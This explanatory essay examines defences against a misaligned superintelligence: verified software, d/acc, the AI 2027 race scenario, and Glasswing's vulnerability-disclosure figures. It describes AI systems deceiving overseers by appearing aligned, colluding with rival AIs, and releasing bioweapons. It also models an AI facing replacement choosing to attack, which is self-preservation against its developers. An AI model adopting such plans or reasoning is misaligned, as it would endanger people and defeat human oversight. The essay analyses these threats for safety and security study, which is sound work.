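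More serious findings have followed. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are keeping their methods secret. But they now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. American and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031 for this move, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). New cryptography can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, and the same article reports that adversaries of the US are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

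The replacements also rest on conjectures. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum signatures. Doubling the key size would compensate, but it would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics that underlies two US post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that against the current standards this attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it isn't clear that it will ever become practical. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for a less efficient family of schemes, so scrutiny by AI can also give people more reason to trust a system.

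Breaking one cryptographic scheme can defeat many defences at once. An attacker who can forge signatures could get past the meta-contract for DNA synthesis without stealing any of the health agencies' keys, so seven agencies that use the same scheme offer little more protection against this attack than one. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that their owners can replace a scheme quickly. Both measures would help, but security would still depend on unproven conjectures.

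### How the gaps change the guarantee

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe keeps the risk of violating the specification below ε, as long as the world model is right. To find a limit that holds in the real world, assume the worst whenever the model is wrong:

*P(specification violated) ≤ ε + P(reality falls outside the model)*

Harm that the specification permits comes on top of this.

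In the chemical plant, the proof limited the daily risk to 0.000048, but the freezing pipe could raise it to almost 0.5%. Sensors ten times as reliable would cut the proven limit to 0.00000048 but leave the total risk at nearly 0.5%. Once the proven part of a system is very safe, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the proof's assumptions are false, and further work on the proof reduces the total very little.

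For frost, engineers can estimate the last term from weather records. They can't do this for an intelligent attacker, who can make the model fail deliberately. For example, someone who controls the plant's heating could freeze the pipe on purpose. Or suppose a chip gives a wrong answer for one input in a trillion. At a million random inputs a day, its owner should expect an error about once in 2,700 years, but an attacker who discovers the bad input can use it repeatedly.

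An attacker who knows that the valve's code has a sound proof will look for weaknesses in the pipes, the chip and the people instead. Peterson and colleagues' claim that formal security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence is therefore true within the proof's model, but outside it a more intelligent attacker has a better chance of finding a case the defenders overlooked. The defenders at least have a list of the assumptions they made, and can concentrate their testing and monitoring on those.

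### What the HACMS attackers could and could not do

HACMS, the DARPA programme that ARIA's new approach builds on, is probably the best field test of verified software. At the outset, professional hackers took over the programme's small quadcopter remotely. Researchers then rebuilt its software, writing flight code in languages that rule out common memory errors.

They also used seL4 as the operating system's core, or kernel, which controls what every other program can access. Its proofs show that the code does what its specification requires and that, with the right settings, one program can't read or alter another's memory without permission. Much of the remaining software had no such proof. On the programme's larger aircraft, a Boeing helicopter called the Unmanned Little Bird, ordinary Linux ran the camera, and seL4 kept Linux isolated from the other software.

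The hackers had six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter, its source code and its documentation, and found no way in. On the helicopter, they were given full control of the camera's compartment from the start. They could crash the software in that compartment, but they couldn't escape from it or disturb the flight controls.

This is good evidence for a design in which a small verified core confines a large amount of unverified software. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find a flaw that human experts missed in six weeks. The proof is a stronger reason for confidence than the failed attack, but only if its assumptions hold.

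One of those assumptions is that the processor works as its manual describes. In January 2018, shortly after HACMS ended, researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let a program read memory it had no permission to read. The seL4 proofs did not rule this out on affected processors, because they assumed the hardware's memory protection worked. The exercise also provides no evidence about bribed mechanics or chips with a hidden back door.

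### One breach among a thousand systems

HACMS tested a few vehicles, whereas a country has many systems that an AI might attack. Suppose there are 1,000 critical systems and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.*

To bring this below 1%, every system would need to be about 100 times safer, with an annual risk of one in 100,000. Improving only the best-defended 900 would not be enough, since the other 100 would still leave a chance of almost 10%.

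If 1,000 systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. If they all rely on one cryptographic scheme, and the only danger is a 0.1% chance that somebody breaks it, the chance of any breach falls to 0.1%, but all 1,000 then fail together. The average number of breached systems per year is one in both cases, but for catastrophic risk, the rare year in which everything fails is much worse.

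The harm from a single breach depends on how the systems are connected. If an intruder in one can move to all the others, the chance of losing all thousand is 63%. If isolation confines every breach to the system where it starts, the chance of five or more breaches in the same year is only about 0.4%. So if a catastrophe would require control of at least five systems, isolation makes it more than 150 times less likely, without making any individual system harder to break into.

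That result assumes that defenders notice intruders and remove them within the year. If they never do, an attacker will hold five or more systems after ten years with a probability of about 97%. Isolation also offers little protection when one system could cause a catastrophe by itself, such as the launch controls for nuclear weapons. Systems that look separate may share a supplier, an administrator or a source of software updates. Isolation weakens the argument that one failure anywhere is fatal, but only if people look for breaches and find those hidden connections.

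### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson doubts that anyone can build the world models that proofs about the physical world require. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the initial state of the world.

Omohundro replied in the comments that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, in the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, and that engineers have formal models of such things as fluids and materials. Another commenter objected that someone who knew only the particle theory, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea how it freezes under pressure. The objection seems right, because a theory can cover everything in principle and still be no use to a verifier that can't do the calculation.

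A better answer from supporters of guaranteed-safe AI is that the model only has to be conservative. The discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, uses the term "sound overapproximation" for a model that includes everything that could really happen, and perhaps much that couldn't. For example, a verifier can prove that a drone will stay clear of a stadium without predicting the wind, by showing that it stays clear in all gusts of up to 100 km/h from any direction. But if the model allowed for gusts of 500 km/h, the verifier could never approve a flight.

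Whether a model can be both safe and useful therefore depends on the subject. Engineers can often find suitable limits for wind, pressure or access to memory, but such limits are much harder to find in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that microbiology would need something like a thousand years of progress before anyone could prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. A narrower specification, such as the rule that a synthesis machine needs a screening authority's signature, avoids the problem by leaving people to judge whether a sequence is harmless.

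Human psychology looks like the hardest case. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asks how anyone could build a sound model of it. If the model allows that any message might persuade anyone of anything, the AI can't send any messages. If it allows for less, it may leave out the argument a superintelligence would use. One workaround is to accept only answers that a machine can check, such as a program with its proof, but the commenter asks what share of valuable work that would cover. The modelling problem has no good answer so far, and that alone defeats a claim of total safety for any arrangement in which a superintelligence talks freely with people who can override the defences.

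The defenders of guaranteed-safe AI also plan to monitor systems while they run, so that people or a backup controller can step in when reality departs from the model. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee, but this guarantee was always relative to a model, and monitoring can reduce the risk that the model leaves out. For example, a thermometer on the plant's pipe could keep the valve shut whenever there is a danger of frost. Monitoring works only for departures that somebody thought to measure and that happen slowly enough to allow a response, and a clever attacker would look for one that doesn't meet those conditions.

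Computational difficulty is a weaker objection. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, describes work in progress proving that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means, roughly, that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Omohundro argued in response to a similar worry that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. The seL4 kernel shows that this is possible, at least for small programs. The labour needed to verify seL4 was a serious objection when Dickson wrote, but it is a much weaker one now that AI can write the proofs.

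Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, but denies that it can substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that using verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This objection applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that powerful chips should run only certified programs, but not to verified firewalls, which don't require anyone to give up capable AI.

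Even perfect infrastructure might not stop a misaligned AGI. In reply to Omohundro, one commenter suggested that such an AGI could leave everyone else's systems alone and build its own in a hidden place, using robots that make more robots. Omohundro called this "potentially huge". The designs he has in mind for lasting safety require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the risk to be highest before that exists.

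## How layered defences are meant to make a takeover too risky to attempt

Proofs can protect computers, but a misaligned AI could also use disease, weapons or persuasion. Vitalik Buterin's proposal for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, covers all of these. No single defence has to be unbreakable, as long as together they leave an attacker with poor odds.

### The four kinds of defence in d/acc

Buterin introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that people won't find the right direction just by pursuing profit. He therefore argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, which he sorts into four kinds.

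| Defence | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and disaster, including the shortages that follow | Satellite internet, ways of living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, wastewater monitoring, vaccines that people can make locally |
| Cyber | Attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs from the user's files |
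| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

The attacker is obvious when a thief empties a digital wallet, but people often disagree about which of two politicians is lying. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, handles such disagreements by showing a correction on a post only when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

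Buterin's best evidence for cyber defence comes from cryptocurrency. Anyone who broke into the right wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, but most of that money has stayed safe for over a decade. However, this has only tested defences against human attackers.

In an update, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin asks how an AI would take over the world and matches a defence to each answer. He calls for cyber defence in case it hacks our computers, biological defence in case it creates a super-plague, and information defence in case it persuades us to trust it or to distrust each other. His list does not cover armed force.

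### Why Buterin wants defence without a centre

The "d" in d/acc also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. He thinks this is one reason the Swiss can leave so much power to their cantons. People on the Eurasian steppe, where attacking was easy, had more need of a strong ruler. Good defences should therefore make freedom easier to keep and reduce the demand for surveillance and coercion. A society that can make vaccines quickly, for example, has less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

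He also argues that the danger often comes from central authorities. In the update he points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of Covid remains disputed, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If one authority runs everybody's defences, everybody is exposed when it makes a mistake or a hostile AI captures it. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

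Suppose 50 countries each have defences that a particular AI could break with a probability of 90%. If the defences are independent, the chance that the AI breaks all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If all the countries buy the same system from the same supplier, that chance rises to 90%. Decentralisation doesn't make any one country safer here, and the AI would still break almost all of the defences, but at least one country would probably be left to respond.

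### The AI 2027 race ending

Buterin's fullest case for resisting a hostile superintelligence is a reply to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Buterin discusses the "race" ending, one of two. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best AI is misaligned but keeps using it because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals. By 2028 this successor is a trusted adviser to most senior US officials, and the armed forces are starting to rely on it. It makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces both. People believe Consensus-1 will keep the peace between their countries. Robot factories spread over much of the planet. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons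 in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin says he expects superhuman AI to arrive later than the scenario does, but he accepts its dates for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters into people's buildings.

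Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, sees no contradiction. In the AI 2027 scenario, the new technologies exist, but almost all the AIs developing them belong to OpenBrain or its Chinese competitor, because the leading companies have absorbed or crushed the others. Those AIs share an interest in making the defences fail.

So the dispute is more about who would have defensive technology than about what it could do. Buterin's argument depends on the second-strongest AI being close behind the strongest and on humanity's side. Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on the exchange, doubts that even hundreds of leading companies would be enough to ensure this, since they would all train AIs with similar methods on similar data.

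Buterin himself was sceptical about such a balance in 2023. The usual alternative to a single global AI project was to have many AIs with none far ahead of the rest, and he called this "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He was drawing on his experience with Ethereum, where it had taken years of deliberate effort to reduce the largest program's share of the network from over 70% to under 45%. He feared that an AI able to improve itself could pull ahead very quickly, and that nothing could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than humans. His 2025 reply doesn't really remove this worry. He concludes from it that spreading AI capabilities widely has become more important, but this doesn't make a balance of power more likely.

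### Three preconditions for a defence that holds

Buterin says defences on the scale he has in mind would work only if three conditions hold. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security in enough of the world. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone else's defences and disable them at once. And it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

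#### Local control of physical security

On the first condition, Buterin argues only that the outcome is still open. Some countries have a centralised national police force, while others have many local ones. Powerful AI would force governments to rebuild physical security anyway, so they could choose either model. They might all come to depend on one contractor, such as the American data company Palantir, or choose open-source systems developed locally.

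Kokotajlo thinks the United States could build up its forces in a way that stays safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs are misaligned, but that it won't in the scenario, because doing so would slow it down in the race with China. Its leaders also decided in 2027 that the AIs were trustworthy, and the AIs are better at politics than anyone who might argue otherwise.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, doubts that police forces could match a national military. A government could give different military units AIs from different companies, but if all of these AIs were misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson replied that any one of them could instead report the others and make a deal with humans. This should make conspiracy riskier for AIs, but only if humans can tell which accusations are true. Finnveden expects humans to lose that ability once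 AIs are capable enough.

#### Defences that an AI cannot hack all at once

Buterin is more confident about the second condition. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts, many of whom think the best anyone can do is repair flaws as they turn up. If only an attacker has a superintelligent tool for finding bugs, the attacker will find a lot of them. But if similar tools are openly available, developers can run them on every program before releasing it, and eventually little will be left for the attacker to find. Buterin also cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of well-made code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a survey he had ChatGPT compile.

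Buterin expects some bugs to survive in software that doesn't need to be secure, where companies will prefer adding features to fixing flaws. Others will survive because human intentions are complicated, which makes it hard to specify exactly what a program should do. He thinks neither kind matters for systems that keep people alive. But the second kind probably does matter, since an incomplete specification left wifi open to attack in 2017.

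His other argument addresses the scenario itself, in which huge numbers of superintelligent copies think thousands of times faster than humans. If even they couldn't write code without such flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reply to anyone who believes both that superintelligence can do almost anything and that secure software is impossible. The argument doesn't help if all the copies work for the attacker.

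The condition fails only if the AI can disable practically everyone's defences before anyone can react, so it doesn't require every system to be secure. To do that, an attacker would want a flaw that many countries share, such as one in a common operating system or chip. So Buterin wants higher standards for hardware too, with factories designed from the start so that people can verify the critical components made there.

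#### An information environment the AI does not control

The third condition concerns persuasion. If an AI convinces people that they don't need to defend themselves, or that anyone who tries to is a criminal, it won't matter how good the available defences are. Buterin's first remedy is a more fragmented internet, in which no single platform reaches everyone.

His second is a personal AI that runs on its owner's device, is loyal to its owner and warns of manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin pictures a human facing a superintelligent persuader with the help of an analyser that is only slightly less intelligent, rather than trying to outargue it alone. He thinks most of the benefit would come from protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, so the analyser doesn't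 have to reach everyone in time. He says many such people already consult several AIs.

Kokotajlo objects that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has, and the one company with a comparable AI has been racing just as hard and has a misaligned AI too. American leaders also wouldn't trust a Chinese analyser, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right. This objection seems decisive for the scenario as written. Personal AI can defend people against a misaligned AI only if somebody has solved alignment for a nearly as capable system, so this defence can supplement alignment but can't replace it.

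A weak checker can be enough when it has a proof to check, but political advice doesn't include a proof. In the race ending, the AI gains most of its influence through ordinary lobbying and excellent advice. Software that looks for scams might find nothing wrong with either.

When some chatbot users developed delusions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. Its absence is a reason not to expect defensive AI to appear in time just because it is possible, though one missing product doesn't show that such tools can't work.

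### The arithmetic of an engineered pandemic

Buterin gives figures for only one of his defences, the one against airborne disease. He suggests that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut transmission fourfold. Tests that told people immediately that they were infected, so that they could stay at home, might cut it another threefold, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system in the airways another 1.5-fold. Together that makes

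*4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.*

These are rough guesses, and he puts the total at perhaps 10- to 20-fold. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If defences push the number below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The usual estimate for measles is 12 to 18. Dividing by Buterin's figures gives:

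| Cut in transmission | If R₀ is 12 | If R₀ is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

So the claim about measles holds at the top of his range but not at the bottom, and his central figure of 18 is only just enough for the higher estimate. Still, a cut too small to stop an outbreak can slow it greatly. At a reproduction number of 18, one case would lead to about 1.9 million in the fifth round of infections, compared with about 19 at a reproduction number of 1.8. The slower spread could leave time to develop a vaccine.

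The calculation assumes that every measure reaches everyone. Suppose filters that cut transmission fourfold cover only half of all contacts between people. Average transmission is then

*0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ¼ = 0.625*

of what it was, which is only a 1.6-fold cut. Even perfect filters in half of all places could do no better than a twofold cut, because the disease would spread as before in the other half. If each of Buterin's three measures independently covers half of all contacts, the total falls from 18-fold to about 2.9-fold, and measles spreads easily. At 90% coverage the total is about 11-fold. If the same 10% of contacts lack all three measures, it is less than 7-fold.

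This makes coverage more important than the strength of any one device. Buterin seems to have had this in mind in the 2025 update, which imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, which protects even people who do nothing, and pocket testers receive an update for the new virus. Only about 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when infected, but the outbreak still disappears in two months. By his later figures, filtering that cuts transmission fourfold everywhere and isolation that cuts it threefold among 60% of people would together cut it about 6.7-fold, enough to stop many diseases but not measles.

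Unlike a natural disease, an attacker can also infect many people directly. If defences keep the reproduction number, R, below 1, each person infected at the start leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including their own, or 10 cases if R is 0.9. An AI that infected a million people by releasing aerosols in a dozen cities could therefore cause about ten million infections despite those defences. This would be a terrible disaster, but most of humanity would survive.

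The weapon in the scenario also depends on nobody noticing it. Ordinary PCR tests find only genetic sequences that somebody already knows to look for. Buterin wants monitors that continuously read whatever genetic material is in the environment, so that they can detect an unfamiliar virus before it causes symptoms. He admits that his biological defences don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules) or the mosquito-sized killer drones that appear in the scenario from 2029. But he doubts that either would bring a sudden and complete victory. He also says that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever anyone did.

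### Deterring an AI that has something to lose

Buterin argues that an AI which already holds a powerful position would be reluctant to risk it on an attack that is likely to fail at least partly. Defences might therefore prevent an attack even if they couldn't defeat the AI.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI attempts a takeover and a 90% chance that an attempt succeeds, so the risk of a takeover is 18%. Defences that cut the chance of success to 60% would reduce the risk to 12%. If the worse odds also reduced the chance of an attempt to 5%, the risk would fall to 3%, and most of the total reduction would come from deterrence.

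To see when this works, count a successful takeover as worth 1 to the AI and a failed one as worth 0. Let *p* be its chance of success, and *w* the value it puts on not attacking. An AI that simply maximises expected value attacks if

*p > w.*

An AI with plenty of computing power and influence, and no reason to fear losing them, might have a *w* of 0.8. Cutting its chance of success from 95% to 70% would deter it. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month with a system that has different goals might have a *w* of 0.05, and it would attack even with a 10% chance of success. To deter it, defenders would have to make success almost impossible, which deterrence was meant to make unnecessary.

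AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores something close to this second case. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in several countries, but they put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Waiting would lower that chance, because the United States has more computing power and is using it to improve an aligned AI called Elara-3. According to a footnote, they fear annihilation less than most humans do, since they expect their rivals to outcompete them eventually and they stand to gain whole galaxies if they win.

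They first try to provoke a war between humans. When the United States responds with restraint, they offer a deal instead and get three-quarters of space, while Elara-3 keeps the rest for the United States and its allies. This fits the inequality, since a fairly reliable 75% is better than a 10% chance of everything. But peace became attractive only because the poor odds were combined with an enormous offer and an aligned AI that was about to overtake them. The scenario is fiction, so it is evidence only that its writers find such behaviour plausible.

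Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how much a misaligned AI would value peace. A commenter on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that the value would be very close to zero, because the AI's goals would have almost nothing in common with ours. If so, poor odds of success alone would do very little to deter it. Davidson suggested that humans could raise the value by promising the AI resources, and that legal institutions would make such promises more credible than those of an AI plotting a takeover. The promise might not have to be large if the AI, like many humans, cared less about each additional unit of resources. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Another commenter argued that no deal with a superintelligence would hold,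 because the AI would betray humans as soon as they stopped being useful.

An AI may also hold back because it expects better odds later. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of succeeding if it attacks now and a 95% chance if it attacks in a year. If it has a 95% chance of remaining in place until then, waiting gives it about a 90% chance of success overall, so it waits. If there is a 50% chance that it will be replaced first, waiting gives it only a 47.5% chance, so attacking now is the better option. In this example, defences that persuade an AI to wait when its position is secure fail to deter it when it is at high risk of being replaced.

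Delaying a takeover helps only if people use the time. In the race ending, the AI considers an open coup as early as December 2027 but decides against it because humans could probably still shut it down. Its successor doesn't attack until mid-2030. In a sense deterrence works for two and a half years, but it makes things worse, because people take each week without an attack as further evidence that the AI is safe. An AI that is waiting for better odds looks the same as an aligned one. To keep a misaligned AI deterred, defences would have to improve at least as fast as its abilities, and people would have to keep testing its motives even when nothing seemed wrong.

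### Routes that nobody listed

Demski's main objection is that Buterin answers the scenario's methods one at a time, while a real superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any humans can think of. Kokotajlo similarly argues that defences run by a friendly but weaker AI could fail because the stronger AI thought of something the weaker one had missed.

An attacker can choose its route, so its chance of success is at least as high as its best route offers. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of succeeding through disease, 80% through hacking and 60% through some method nobody has imagined. If defenders cut the first two to 10% each, the AI still has a 60% chance. It can also combine methods. One commenter suggested that an AI could design a pathogen that gets past the usual filters, keep a list of people with better protection and attack them another way at the same time.

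This is a strong objection to any claim that hardening makes humanity safe from a superintelligence, but a weaker one to hardening as a second layer. In the example, the AI's chance of success still falls from 90% to 60%, which might be enough to deter it. Some defences also work against attacks nobody predicted. Food stores and local power supplies help after almost any disaster, and clean air offers some protection against pathogens that don't exist yet. The AI also lacks complete information. It can't rehearse an attack on the whole world, and testing even part of one might give it away. But nobody can estimate the real figure that the 60% stands for, so nobody can know how much the listed defences have achieved.

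Kokotajlo conceded part of Buterin's case. He wrote that real events would probably be much less clean than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words. He could imagine "something more like a messy war" than a single decisive strike, but he still thought humanity's position would be grim, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

Kokotajlo's reason is that Buterin's 2025 list leaves out armed force. He agrees that the three preconditions, if they hold, could prevent a sudden and total victory. But even if a superintelligence couldn't hack France's power grid or network, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. An AI with such an army could accept the risk of a failed first strike because it would expect to win the war that followed.

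## Whether software flaws are being removed faster than they can be exploited

Buterin hopes developers will use AI to find their own mistakes before attackers do. In 2026, software companies and AI developers tried this on a large scale. AI was very good at finding flaws, but the people who fix them have not kept up.

### Why defenders might run out of flaws to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A finished program contains a limited amount of code and therefore a limited number of vulnerabilities. Once developers fix one, nobody can use it against the new version. Developers can also search their code before release, when attackers haven't seen it yet. If searching becomes cheap and thorough enough, attackers should eventually find no vulnerabilities, and software security would favour defence.

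This works neatly for a program that never changes, but most programs do. Let *N* be the number of vulnerabilities in the software people are running, *r* the share that disappears each year, and *b* the number that new code adds. A year later the number is

*N × (1 − r) + b,*

and over time it settles at *b/r*. Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerabilities at the start, half of them disappear each year, and new code adds 100. The number falls to 600, then 400, and levels off at 200. Getting rid of 90% a year would lower the final level only to about 111. But if developers caught 95% of the new vulnerabilities before release, *b* would fall to 5 and the final level to 10. In the long run it matters more to release clean code than to patch old code quickly. AI also makes it easier to write code, though, and five times as much code with the same number of flaws per line would raise the final level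 from 10 to 50.

The argument also requires that users install the fixes, since *N* counts the flaws in software people are running, and that defenders have tools as good as the attacker's. Suppose the defenders' AI finds 900 of a program's 1,000 vulnerabilities and they fix them all. An attacker with the same AI will probably find the same 900 and gain nothing, but one whose AI finds another 90 can exploit all 90.

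Good tools for finding flaws are already widely available. *Revelio* (2026) describes a system in which cheap language models scan a program's files for possible memory errors, and finds it very effective without any model that is closed to the public. Such tools help ordinary defenders against ordinary attackers. But hardening is supposed to stop misaligned AI, and one more capable than any tool the defenders have would be able to exploit flaws faster than they could remove them.

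### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the discovery of a flaw until the owner of an affected machine installs a patch (a corrected version of the code), so its length varies between machines. Before the owner can install the patch, somebody has to confirm the flaw, tell the software's maintainers, and write, test and release the fix.

By convention, researchers who find a flaw keep the details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. If the chance of that is 1% a week, the risk is about 2% over two weeks and 23% over half a year. If better AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, the two-week risk rises to 19%. So when attackers search faster, defenders have to patch faster to keep the risk the same.

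### What Project Glasswing found

The largest test so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the first results, as of 22 May. The model had found 23,019 suspected flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious ones and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% deserved the serious rating. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been patched.

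Comparing totals that cover flaws of every severity helps show how this has changed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded Anthropic's public count as of May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated that count.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
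| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but the number without one has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, the total number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

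That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports will never need a patch. Reviewers had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before Anthropic passed them on, so some of those may be false alarms. Other reports describe real flaws in code that attackers can't normally reach, and maintainers may reasonably leave those unpatched.

### How many flaws maintainers have really fixed

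A much lower figure has circulated in the press. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 of 37,966 findings had a fix, and calls the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, a security company, took the number from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

The count of 217 ledger entries marked as fixed is correct, but the headline figure on Anthropic's dashboard for the same day is 629. In September, VulnCheck had already found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Over the next two months, the ledger gained only 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. The reason for the gap is unclear. VulnCheck has separately tracked 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger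 figure is too low, since developers often publish a CVE together with its fix.

Dividing by 37,966 is also misleading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that total as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability the model produced, before anyone checked it. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The share fixed is 4% of the 5,087 reports by the ledger's count and 12% by the dashboard's. Both are low, but well above the 0.6% that VulnCheck's comparison implies.

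Anthropic defines the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck also reads them as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but under that definition they are not evidence of rediscovery by outsiders. Such rediscovery would be important because attackers could presumably find the flaws too. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and similarly concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism holds up and part rests on a reading the data don't support.

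VulnCheck makes a stronger case against the headline accuracy rate. By November, reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but this includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Unreviewed findings can be much less accurate. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic launched a service that sends unreviewed AI reports to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck looked at the 34 reports published for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed the other nine. One project is a small sample, but most of the reports its maintainers had assessed took up their time without revealing a vulnerability.

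The security expert Bruce Schneier had doubts early on. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but found it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

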